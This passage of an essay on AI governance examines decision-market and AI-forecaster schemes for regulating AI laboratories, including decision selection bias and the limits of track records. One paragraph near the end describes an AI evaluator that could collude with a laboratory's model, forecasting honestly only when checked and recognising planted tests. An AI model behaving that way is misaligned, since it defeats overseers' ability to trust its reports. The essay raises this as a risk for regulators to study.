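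Each market refunds its trades if the government does the other thing. Suppose a contract pays $1 if there is a war, and trades count only if the troops move. If the troops have a probability *r* of moving, and war would then have a probability *p*, a trader who buys at a price *c* expects to gain

*r*(*p* − *c*) + (1 − *r*) × 0

This is zero when *c* = *p*, so the price should settle at *p* even if the troops will probably stay. But few people will bother to correct the price of a contract that will almost certainly end in a refund. If *r* is 1.5% and the price is 20 cents too low, a buyer expects to gain only 0.3 cents per contract. As *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* points out, she could earn 4% in a savings account instead.

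Futarchy is Hanson's name for government by decision market. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, he divides it into voting on values and betting on beliefs. Voters choose a measure of national welfare, traders estimate that measure with and without each proposed law, and a law passes if the estimate is higher with it. Abaluck's scheme covers only risk and uses AI evaluators instead of traders, but it also lets a conditional forecast determine what happens next.

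Hanson would probably not try futarchy first in AI laboratories. He writes in *Futarchy Futurism* that small, secretive organizations are poor candidates because traders must be able to learn about a decision and bet on it without revealing who they are. He also recommends starting with decisions whose results come quickly.

The troop example shows the main difficulty. Governments tend to move troops to places where they expect a war, so the price of war could be higher if the troops move, even if moving them would deter an attack.

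### A laboratory whose releases look safe

The same thing can happen when a laboratory decides whether to release a model. In this invented case, 20% of models are dangerous. The laboratory tests them and releases 90% of the safe ones but only 10% of the dangerous ones. A safe model has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident if the laboratory releases it and none otherwise. A dangerous model has a 30% chance if the laboratory releases it and a 10% chance if it doesn't, because someone might steal it or misuse it internally. For every 1,000 models, the expected figures are:

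| | Safe models | Dangerous models | Incidents | Risk per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models the laboratory releases | 720 | 20 | 7.2 + 6 = 13.2 | 13.2/740 = 1.8% |
| Models it withholds | 80 | 180 | 0 + 18 = 18 | 18/260 = 6.9% |
| If it released every model | 800 | 200 | 8 + 60 = 68 | 68/1,000 = 6.8% |
| If it withheld every model | 800 | 200 | 0 + 20 = 20 | 20/1,000 = 2.0% |

The conditional forecasts in the first two rows make release look much safer than withholding, although releasing a model raises its risk whether it is safe or dangerous. Release looks safer because the laboratory mostly releases safe models. An agency that took the forecasts as advice and ordered every model released would raise incidents from 31 to 68 per thousand models.

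Both conditional forecasts are correct. For someone who wants to know how risky this laboratory's releases are, 1.8% is the right figure. It is misleading only for someone who wants to change how the laboratory chooses, as a regulator does. A trigger set at 5% would fire on the causal forecast of 6.8% but not on the conditional forecast for release.

More careful testing makes the conditional forecasts more misleading. If the laboratory released 99% of safe models and 1% of dangerous ones, the forecasts would be 1.1% for release and 9.6% for withholding. If it instead chose by tossing a coin, the forecasts would equal the causal figures.

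Abaluck's example question asks forecasters to assume that OpenAI deploys GPT-7 without enhanced biological safeguards. One forecaster might reason that OpenAI would do this only if its tests had found the model harmless, and give a low probability. Another might reason that OpenAI would do it only in a desperate race with a competitor, and give a high probability. Both would be answering the question as written, but neither would be estimating what difference the safeguards make.

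AI forecasters do treat a policy's passage as evidence about the events that led to it. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage if the United States passed a pause on frontier training before the end of 2026. The model gave a probability of 62% with a pause and 8% without one. In its written reasoning, it gave a pause only a 1.5% chance of passing and assumed that Congress would pass one so soon only after a severe shock, which would account for both the law and the damage. A policymaker who saw only the two probabilities could conclude that a pause makes such damage nearly eight times as likely.

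### The coin that traders overpriced

Hanson has known about this problem, which he calls decision selection bias, since at least 1999. The debate revived in June 2025, when the blogger Dynomight called it futarchy's "fundamental flaw" and described a market that should go wrong predictably. Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, then built that market.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson describes betting markets on two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B gives the same result on every flip, and there is a 59% chance that this result is heads and a 41% chance that it is tails. Traders buy and sell contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. A day before trading ends, everyone learns which kind of coin B is. The organizer then flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds all trades on the other.

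Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but Manifold's traders soon pushed the price of B up to 90 cents. They had good reason to. If B turns out to be an always-tails coin, its price collapses, the organizer flips A and buyers of B get their money back. If B always lands heads, the organizer flips it and they collect $1. They can lose only if the organizer flips an always-tails coin by mistake. If there is a 14% chance of choosing the wrong coin in either case, a contract on B is worth

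0.59 × 0.86 / (0.59 × 0.86 + 0.41 × 0.14) = 0.90

or 90 cents.

In this market the prices became accurate before the decision, because everyone learned what B was. Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which the organizer might have to choose first. Every day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that trading ends and a 1 in 30 chance that traders learn what B is. Until either happens, B is worth about 74 cents by the same reasoning. Half the time, trading ends first and the organizer flips B, the worse coin. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but B would still cost more than A if B's chance of being an always-heads coin were 50%.

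Hanson agrees that using such prices naively would be a mistake. He says the problem arises because traders set a price before new information arrives, and someone then uses that information to decide. His solution is to open a market just before every moment when the organizer could choose, with coin A, coin B, and waiting as the options, so that choosing B means choosing it based on what people know when they trade.

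Manifold's newsletter also defended futarchy by comparing the coin market to gerrymandering, a real fault of representative government but not a reason to abandon it. The newsletter objected that nobody deciding on a policy knows the exact odds, or knows that a crucial fact will come out the day before the decision. That makes the coin market an extreme case, but AI laboratories often run tests between a forecast and a release and base their decision on the results.

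The newsletter reported a second experiment, in which Manifold's traders used decision markets to choose their moves in a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors. They won 4–3. Someone who chose at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is little evidence for or against futarchy.

Abaluck's rule for ending a pause could end it too early. Under the rule, work resumes once the forecast probability of disaster "if development resumed" has stayed low for a while. Suppose an audit has an even chance of clearing the laboratory, and the risk of resuming is 1% if it does and 20% if it doesn't. Resuming today, before the audit is finished, then carries a risk of 10.5%. But an evaluator that expects work to resume only after a clean audit would correctly answer 1%, and that answer could end the pause before the auditors finish. Asking for the risk if work resumed today, on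 present evidence, would avoid this.

### What the decision maker knows

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson explains that conditional and causal estimates differ only if the decision depends on information that is not in the market price. His example, which he says he designed as a worst case, is a board that knows exactly what a company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders have only a rough idea. He suggests letting market prices determine the decision directly, or letting people who know what the decision maker knows trade in the market. He thinks large distortions are rare.

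Abaluck's evaluators come close to satisfying Hanson's condition because they can read the laboratory's test results, which gives them an advantage over a public market. An evaluator that already knows a model is dangerous learns nothing more about the model from the laboratory's choice, so it will forecast 30% for release and 10% for withholding.

A conditional forecast can still mislead if the laboratory's staff know something they haven't written down. Suppose an evaluator has read the files and still thinks a model is 50% likely to be dangerous, while the staff can tell safe from dangerous as well as before. The evaluator would forecast a 3.9% risk if the model is released and 9% if it is withheld, but the causal risks would be 15.5% and 5%. These errors are larger than they would be for an average model because the evaluator is more uncertain about this one and can infer more from the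 laboratory's choice.

In January 2026, Alexander suggested a workaround in *Mantic Monday*. Besides the usual pair of conditional markets, an organizer would run a second pair in which traders bet on what the first pair's prices will be just before the decision. His example is an election in which an oil discovery would help both the economy and the governing party. By election eve everyone will know whether oil has been found, so the first pair's prices will no longer reflect what the election result would reveal about it.

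This works for the laboratory if forecasters will learn its test results before it decides. They would then forecast 1% for release and 0% for withholding if the model is safe, and 30% and 10% if it is dangerous. Today's best prediction of those forecasts is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8% for release and 0.2 × 10% = 2.0% for withholding, which match the causal figures. But if the laboratory keeps the results secret until it decides, the forecasts just before the decision will still be 1.8% for release and 6.9% for withholding, and predictions of them will be just as misleading. Alexander acknowledges that such hidden information would remain a problem.

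### The argument that futarchy is parasitic

Some critics of futarchy think letting the market choose policies makes things worse. They call futarchy parasitic because traders profit from betting on the state of the country while the market chooses bad policies that harm it.

The main example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull at public expense. In this example, national welfare will be 100 in good times and 50 in bad, each is equally likely, and the statue would reduce welfare by 2. If traders believe that the market approves such projects in 80% of good times and only 20% of bad times, they should expect welfare of 88 if it approves the statue and 60 if it doesn't. The market would therefore approve a harmful statue because traders take approval as a sign of good times. It would likewise reject a useful rescue package if they took approval as a sign that a crisis was coming.

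Hanson would reply that traders learn nothing from approval once everyone can see the prices that determine it. If the market were certain to approve the statue, traders would expect welfare of only 73 with it, the average of 75 minus the statue's cost. But they might still believe that a rejection would signal a slump. Nobody would lose money on that belief, because the market would refund every trade that depended on a rejection.

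A rich enough trader could break this belief, though, by pushing the rejection price above 73. The statue would then be rejected, and the trader could expect to collect 75 on contracts bought for less. So the critics have shown that a market can create the problem without any outside secret, but not that it usually will. Their argument is most worrying when traders are unsure about the state of the world and expect others to know more, which is also when a market would be most useful.

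Hanson has not always treated causes as important. When the writer Sunil Suri asked how futarchy would establish that a policy had caused an outcome, Hanson replied that there was "simply no need", since a government should just choose the option with the highest expected value. Yet *Decision Selection Bias* begins by accepting that decision makers want to know what each choice would cause. The release example supports this view, because someone who compared 1.8% with 6.9% and picked the lower risk would choose wrongly.

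### Tossing a coin for the decision

The most reliable way to get a causal forecast is to make some decisions at random and count only the bets on those. Hanson describes a decision maker who rolls two dice and, on a double one, tosses a coin to choose the policy. Forecasts for those cases can't reflect the decision maker's reasons, because the coin toss determines the policy.

If the laboratory did this, a coin toss would decide whether to release about 28 of every 1,000 models. Forecasters who knew nothing else about these models would put the chance of an incident at 6.8% if the model is released and 2.0% if it is withheld. Expected incidents would rise by only about 0.4 per 1,000 models, but the laboratory would release nearly three dangerous models by coin toss. No regulator could defend that if an incident might kill a million people.

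Hanson prefers a less disruptive method: randomly cancelling about 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise approve. Applying this to releases would be much safer. The laboratory would withhold 37 of the 740 models it had planned to release, of which 36 would be safe and one dangerous. The withheld models would have an average risk of 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for the released ones, so the comparison would correctly show that releasing these models makes them riskier. The drawback is that the public would not get 37 useful models.

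The randomly withheld models need a separate forecast, as one of Hanson's readers noticed. If forecasters group them with the 260 models that the laboratory withheld on purpose, the forecast risk from withholding falls only from 6.9% to 6.1%, and release still looks safer. The method also doesn't show what would happen if the laboratory released the models it considers dangerous, but few regulators would need an experiment to decide whether to allow that.

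Letting bets count in only a few cases also makes manipulation cheap. Suppose bets count in one case out of 36, and in the rest the agency follows the prices and bets are refunded. A company that wants a release can then bet to move the price in its favor and get its money back 35 times out of 36.

Traders with no stake in the decision can also have reasons to distort the forecast. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that a fully informed trader may profit by causing a decision market to choose a worse option. Suppose an agency will adopt whichever of two safeguards has the better forecast. The market correctly gives safeguard X a 70% chance of working, but it gives safeguard Y 30% when a trader knows the chance is 60%. If he corrects only Y's forecast, the agency adopts X, trades on Y don't count and he earns nothing. If he also pushes X down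 to 50%, the agency adopts Y and he is paid for improving Y's forecast. *Carroll Mechanisms* points to later work by computer scientist Yiling Chen on preventing this by requiring some randomness in the decision.

### Whether AI forecasters can separate causes from clues

An agency can ask AI forecasters about any number of unlikely actions, because there are no bets to refund when an action isn't taken. AI forecasters can also answer a causal question directly, even if nobody could ever settle a bet on it. For example, an agency could ask an evaluator to imagine that a coin toss had decided the release, but without a real toss it would have no outcome to check the answer against.

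It is unclear how well AI forecasters answer conditional questions. Alexander reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested them about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and seemed not to grasp the concept fully. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They thought AI forecasters were still worse at such questions than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess how the AIs compared with an average smart person. The institute expected better measurements within a few months. Claude Opus 5's answer about a pause suggests that grasping the concept would not be enough, since the model understood the conditional question well but still gave an answer that would mislead a policymaker.

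An evaluator can build a causal forecast by splitting the question into cases. For the laboratory, the evaluator would forecast the risk of release separately for safe and dangerous models, then weight each forecast by how common that kind is among all models, not just those the laboratory releases. This gives 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%. With ten yes-or-no factors there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 cases, too many for a person but manageable for a machine. According to Alexander, at least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method depends on including every factor that influences both the decision and the outcome. If the evaluator doesn't think to split models by how dangerous they are, the other splits may not help.

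Testing causal forecasts is difficult because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see what the decision caused, then compare the result with the forecasts. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, but the tests could show whether a model's accuracy drops when a question changes from ordinary to conditional to causal.

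FutureSearch already sells what it calls decision forecasts. It tells its system to imagine advising the decision maker, who will choose soon, and to forecast the outcome of each option as a separate hypothetical. The company says this works when one specific person decides, that person supplies the relevant information, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to reverse. A grant meets all four conditions, but a pause on AI development fails the last because Abaluck designed it to be reversible. FutureSearch also says it did not solve its own example about pause legislation.

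FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* tried the method on Hanson's question of whether to fire a chief executive. For eight large companies, the system forecast earnings per share three years ahead, both if the board kept the chief executive and if it decided to replace them. The median forecast was lower with a replacement for all eight companies, though the difference was usually small compared with the uncertainty. In a second run, seven of the eight differences changed by less than 30 cents.

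FutureSearch takes this stability as a reason to trust the results, but a system that makes the same mistaken assumption twice will also give stable answers. Small changes to the question affected the results more. In an earlier version, in which boards appointed a named successor willing to take the job, several replacements were forecast to add value. For Tesla, replacing Elon Musk made almost no difference to forecast earnings but cut the forecast share price by a quarter, from $430 to $320. A board that saw only one of these forecasts would not know how much the result depended on the choice of measure.

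### Forecasts that prevent their own test

A forecast that triggers a pause changes the future it describes. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 20% if a laboratory carries on and 2% if it pauses, and a forecast of 10% or more triggers a pause. If evaluators simply forecast the chance of a disaster, no answer can be right. A forecast of 20% starts a pause, which reduces the risk to 2%, while a forecast of 2% lets the laboratory carry on, which raises it to 20%.

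Abaluck avoids this by asking about the risk if the laboratory continues. But if a forecast causes the laboratory to pause, that forecast goes untested. An evaluator that forecasts a 12% risk when it should forecast 1% could therefore stop one laboratory after another without any outcome counting against it.

Auditors can still test part of an evaluator's forecast. If it relied on a safeguard having failed, they can check whether the safeguard did fail, but they can't observe how many people would have died if the laboratory had continued. Letting randomly chosen laboratories continue after the trigger fired would provide outcomes to score, but it would mean accepting the risks that the trigger exists to prevent.

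Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. *Carroll Mechanisms* mentions voters who respond to election predictions. Alexander recounts a more direct case, in which traders bet on which words would be said on an earnings call held by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the market, and he read out five of the words at the end of the call. Similarly, a laboratory that saw its published forecast rising toward the level that would trigger a pause might rush to release a model before the pause began, making the forecast come true.

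Abaluck admits that his forecasts do not show which action is right. An agency deciding whether to pause needs more than a forecast of the risk of carrying on. It also needs to know what a pause would do, including whether pausing would leave a dangerous model easier to steal or help a less careful rival catch up.

### What publishing every price would leave out

A second laboratory could have the same conditional forecasts, 1.8% for release and 6.9% for withholding, but choose which models to release at random. Its releases do make its models safer, because outside researchers find their faults. An agency should encourage releases at this laboratory, but the same policy at the first would more than double the number of incidents.

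An agency could publish the price of every contract, each evaluator's forecast and the pooling rule, and still no one could use them to tell these two laboratories apart. The forecasts would be equally well calibrated in both cases, so their track record wouldn't help either. The laboratories differ in why they release models, and anyone who reads the forecasts as advice has to assume something about those reasons, often without noticing.

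We know about Claude Opus 5's assumption about the pause only because it wrote down how it thought such a law would come about. An agency could likewise ask every evaluator to explain what would lead the laboratory to make this choice, and to estimate how much of the forecast comes from those causes rather than from the choice itself. It could then ask for a second forecast that assumes a coin toss made the choice. If the two forecasts differed greatly, the agency would have a reason not to act on the first.

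## Whether a good track record can replace an explanation

Explanations take time to write and read, and an evaluator's explanation may not describe how it actually made its forecast, so a regulator might prefer to check how often the evaluator has been right. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and few people think their patients should have waited for an explanation. If evaluators were just as reliable about disasters, a regulator could find and correct their errors without seeing their methods, and the last premise of the argument against delegation would be false.

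### Why a record might be better than an explanation

Some of the best evidence for relying on track records is that experts with convincing explanations have forecast badly. In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed about where it was heading. He collected testable predictions from a wide range of experts and waited to see which came true. Harford reports that the experts did barely better than random guessing. Their reasons had sounded convincing, so people who judged them by those reasons would have kept trusting them. Harford thinks language models are just as good at producing convincing justifications.

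Alexander goes further in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which considers how chatbots could give opinions on controversial subjects without just repeating the views of the companies that make them. He suggests that people could certify whichever method of answering such questions predicts best on forecasting tests. If AI forecasters still disagreed, perhaps because a company or government had biased one of them, they could bet against one another. People could then trust whichever forecaster won the others' money, or use the market price.

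A track record can help a regulator when evaluators disagree. If one forecasts a 2% risk and another 12%, a laboratory can pay clever people to argue for 2%, but it can't change which evaluator has been more accurate. A record can also reveal an error that nobody understands. For example, anyone could correct the older models' lean towards "yes" on Metaculus questions by subtracting the average excess, without knowing what caused it.

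### What a Brier score rewards

The usual measure of a forecaster's record is the Brier score, for which lower is better. Suppose AI companies announce 100 release dates and miss 30 of them. A forecaster who gives every date a 30% chance of slipping scores 0.21. A second forecaster gives 60 of the dates a 10% chance of slipping and the other 40 a 60% chance. If 6 of the 60 and 24 of the 40 slip, her score is

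(54 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9² + 16 × 0.6² + 24 × 0.4²) / 100 = 0.15

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The second scores better because she can tell risky dates from safe ones, an ability that statisticians call resolution. A third forecaster sorts the dates the same way but is overconfident, giving 1% and 90% instead of 10% and 60%. He scores 0.191, so his overconfidence cancels about two-thirds of what he gained by sorting.

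A forecasting score means little until someone compares it with the score for always giving the base rate on the same questions. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models questions from Polymarket without letting them search the web. On about 1,500 questions that closed after the models' training data ended, four versions of Claude scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecaster who gave the base rate every time would have scored about 0.216, which is only slightly worse. Forecasting systems that can search do much better.

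### Whether AI forecasters have caught up with people

In June 2026, Abaluck judged the best AI models to be about as accurate as the median member of the public and still behind superforecasters. A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had caught up with superforecasters. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test, with questions drawn from prediction markets and public data such as stock prices. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

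Harford reports that by October, superforecasters scored 68.9 on ForecastBench's index, compared with 68.8 for the best specialized AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for general language models with no special tuning. The index is 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. Perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. The top two scores correspond to adjusted Brier scores of 0.0967 and 0.0973.

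But the superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, while the AI systems keep answering new questions. The institute adjusts for the difference in difficulty, but warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally rely heavily on both discussion and updating. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the main problem with using the old forecasts.

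ForecastBench also gives forecasters the market price on its market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether 527 entries had improved on that price. 442 did significantly worse than they would have by repeating it. After a correction for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price would have scored about 70.9. Much of an AI forecaster's record on these questions may therefore come from the market, which couldn't help an evaluator with questions about what a laboratory keeps secret.

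The forecasting site Metaculus runs a fairer comparison. Its professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest scores on December 1. A negative score means that a team of leading bots did worse than a team of ten professionals:

| Season | Bots' average score per question | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
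|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The best individual forecasters are still human. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. The spring comparison of the two teams used only 99 questions, and Metaculus calculated that the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 4.87 points in the professionals' favor to 2.37 in the bots'. The teams are therefore close, but they might not be equal.

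Results are similar in the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete individually on about fifty questions a season. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who has been working with Preseen, compares these contests to exhibition matches.

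Luck matters a great deal in contests this short. Partway through the summer Cup, Alexander found that only two people and two bots from the spring's top ten were among the leaders again, and another of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th. An agency that certified each season's winner would often pick one that had just been lucky. Abaluck's analysis of ForecastBench avoids this problem by using earlier rounds to pick the model expected to do best, then scoring it on the next round. An agency could choose its evaluators the same way.

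### How many quiet years it takes

AI forecasters have thus earned about as much trust as the best people on ordinary questions. Forecasts of disasters are much harder to check. Suppose one evaluator gives a laboratory a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year and another gives it 0.1%. The first evaluator then gives a 99% chance of no disaster, and the second gives 99.9%. A year without a disaster favors the lower forecast by a factor of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.

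After *n* comparable and independent questions with no disaster, the evidence favors the lower forecast by (0.999/0.99)<sup>*n*</sup>. For this to reach 20 to 1,

*n* = ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.996 / 0.00905 ≈ 331

At one question a year for each of five laboratories, 331 questions would take 66 years. Asking every month wouldn't help, because a month carries about a twelfth of the risk and so provides about a twelfth of the evidence. The laboratories also aren't independent, since they use similar techniques. And a quiet year with today's models isn't comparable to a year with much more capable ones.

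A single disaster would favor the 1% forecast over the 0.1% forecast by 10 to 1, but the system is meant to prevent disasters. Even if the 0.1% forecast is correct, the chance of at least one disaster in 331 questions is 28%.

A market between the two evaluators would be just as slow. If they start with equal amounts of money and bet by the Kelly rule, their money shifts in proportion to the evidence. The evaluator that forecast 0.1% would need the same 331 quiet questions to hold 20 of every 21 dollars. Alexander's proposal could take much longer to identify the better evaluator than to identify the better election forecaster.

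For ordinary risks, a track record builds up much faster. If events really happen 5% of the time, about 60 questions, or roughly one season of the Metaculus Cup, are enough on average to favor a forecast of 5% over one of 15% by 20 to 1.

Brier scores also barely penalize large proportional errors about rare events. If the true risk is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% worsens the expected score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. That is an eighth of the Brier score difference between 68.9 and 68.8 on ForecastBench's index. An evaluator could underestimate the risk of every disaster tenfold and still rank near the top of the leaderboard.

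A test of this kind has already failed to settle one disagreement about disasters. In the 2022 tournament on extinction, the AI experts' median estimate of the risk from AI was nearly eight times the superforecasters'. Participants also answered 38 questions about nearer events, which were resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts in the tournament's various subjects had been about equally accurate on these questions. The results therefore gave no reason to prefer one group's view of extinction to the other's.

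### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters with good records have done worse than usual at predicting AI progress, the subject that matters most here. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts about AI with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

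For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score reached 94% by September.

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical questions, each with a $1 million prize. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. In September, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic who had been working with Claude posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027.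 In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem of this kind.

One surprise after a 5% forecast proves little, because it should happen one time in twenty. It is more worrying that so many forecasts missed in the same direction. These errors weren't independent, since a single unexpected acceleration in AI could cause all of them. But a regulator would face the same acceleration, and an evaluator who underestimated what a model can do would also tend to underestimate the harm someone could do with it.

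Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. Respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast for a test of cybersecurity skills was 20 percentage points too low. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubt that forecasters have any special problem with AI.

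Todd's account of his own mistakes shows what an explanation can add to a score. He had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes. From his scores alone, he would have learned to aim higher, but not how much higher for a benchmark where AI was at 2% and for one where it was at 50%.

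Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. His movement is putting much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that AI forecasters were probably not good at this kind of question, but admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time they seriously challenged his views.

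His reason was reasonable, since AI experts have sometimes predicted the future of AI better than superforecasters. (He could also have accepted the forecast and kept campaigning, because a 1% chance of a very valuable treaty may justify the effort.) But a laboratory could give the same reason for ignoring a 12% forecast of a biological disaster, which is at least as different from the questions in a forecasting tournament as a treaty is. Unless a regulator decides in advance which questions a track record covers, people will tend to accept the record when they like the forecast.

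### Testing evaluators on milder events

Because disasters are rare, Abaluck proposes scoring evaluators on more frequent events. Some of his tests concern business, such as how a company's valuation changes after it releases a model, while others are closer to the dangers. For instance, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview the code for training a small neural network and asked it to make the training faster. The model sped up the training by a factor of about 52, compared with 4 for a skilled person. Evaluators could predict how well later models would do on larger versions of this task. They could also predict how well a model will solve problems in virology experiments, or how many people it will persuade, on a fixed budget, to exercise or buy a product.

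The plan would be a useful test of whether reading a laboratory's files gives evaluators an advantage over superforecasters and markets. It also includes benchmark results, which forecasters have often underestimated, so an agency could find out within months whether its evaluators make the same mistake. But the evaluators' track record would support a forecast of disaster only if their skill carried over in several ways.

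For a good track record to replace an explanation, an AI evaluator would have to handle small probabilities as well as it handles moderate ones. An agency could test part of this because AI forecasts are cheap. It could ask thousands of questions about unusual events, such as factory fires and product recalls, and check whether events the evaluator rates at 1% happen ten times as often as those it rates at 0.1%. A good result would show that the evaluator can assign small probabilities sensibly, but not that it understands pathogens.

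They would also have to be right about the steps that the tests leave out. The imaginary evaluator that broke a biological disaster into steps multiplied a 20% chance of an attempt, a 5% chance that the model supplies what the group lacks, and a 10% chance of a million deaths to get 0.1%. Abaluck's biology tests bear mainly on the 5%. If that figure were right but the other two should have been 40% and 50%, the true risk would be 1%. The evaluator could have a flawless record on every benchmark and still underestimate the risk tenfold.

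The evaluators would have to stay honest even when there is a strong incentive to deceive. A laboratory has much more to gain from hiding evidence that would stop its work than from hiding a release date. An evaluator that planned to collude with a laboratory's model would have good reason to forecast accurately whenever the agency could check, so its record would look the same as an honest evaluator's until the one forecast that mattered. The agency could plant false evidence of danger in a practice set of files and see whether the forecast rose, but a capable model might recognize the test.

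Finally, the evaluator would have to keep its skill when it is upgraded. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 on 34 questions about geopolitics, while the newer Opus 4.6 did worse on the same questions, scoring 0.229. The sample is small, and the two models' overall scores were much closer, but the result shows why an agency can't assume that a new version will forecast as well as the old one. If the agency keeps the old version, the evaluator may fall behind the models it is judging.

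Testing each new version on past questions would be quicker than waiting for the answers to new ones. Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that such tests are error-prone because information about the answers often leaks into them. An agency could reduce the leaks by giving the evaluator only a laboratory's files as they stood on an earlier date, though the model might still have learned about later events in training.

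### Where a record is enough

A regulator can rely on a track record alone to decide which laboratory to inspect first. Suppose that month after month, the laboratories an evaluator ranks as riskiest have the most security incidents. The regulator can inspect those laboratories first without knowing how the evaluator ranks them. It will soon see whether the ranking still works, and a mistake wastes one visit.

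A laboratory can't learn what to fix from a track record alone, even a perfect one. De Neufville thinks decision makers have struggled to use probabilities without explanations because they also need to know why something is likely and what would make it less likely.

A track record also can't establish that the risk of a disaster is 0.1% rather than 1%. An explanation can't prove this either, but it can show which parts of the forecast a record supports. In the three-step forecast, hundreds of scored predictions might support the 5%, while nothing comparable supports the 20% or the 10%. Critics could then concentrate on those two figures and bring in historians of terrorism and epidemiologists, even ones who have never seen a laboratory's code.

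Track records also expose false alarms better than false reassurance. If an evaluator forecasts a 10% annual risk when the true risk is 1%, about 31 questions that resolve without the event favor the lower figure by 20 to 1, as long as the laboratories keep working. An evaluator that forecasts 0.1% when the true risk is 1% can go uncorrected for decades. Under Abaluck's rule, a low forecast ends a pause, so a regulator most needs the evaluators' reasons when deciding whether to let a laboratory resume.

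## Whether the alternatives to forecasts are more open

Delegating a decision to a forecast aggregator hides something only if an alternative would have shown it. The main alternatives are tests of what a model can do, the developer's own judgment with outside review, and expert committees. Each also needs a question, methods for answering it, a way to combine the answers, and a trigger for action, and outsiders can't easily see some of these.

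### Thresholds and the tests behind them

Many AI companies have promised to act if a model reaches a stated level of ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, helped devise these "if-then commitments" in 2023. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) gives a typical example. If a model could guide an unskilled person through developing a biological weapon, the company must be confident that the model refuses such requests and that nobody can steal it and train the refusals away. A company that can't yet meet these conditions stops improving its models until it can.

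Painter, METR's policy director, likes that people can agree on such a rule while disagreeing about how fast AI will improve. Someone who thinks dangerous abilities are decades away gives up little by accepting it, because if she is right, nothing will trigger it for decades.

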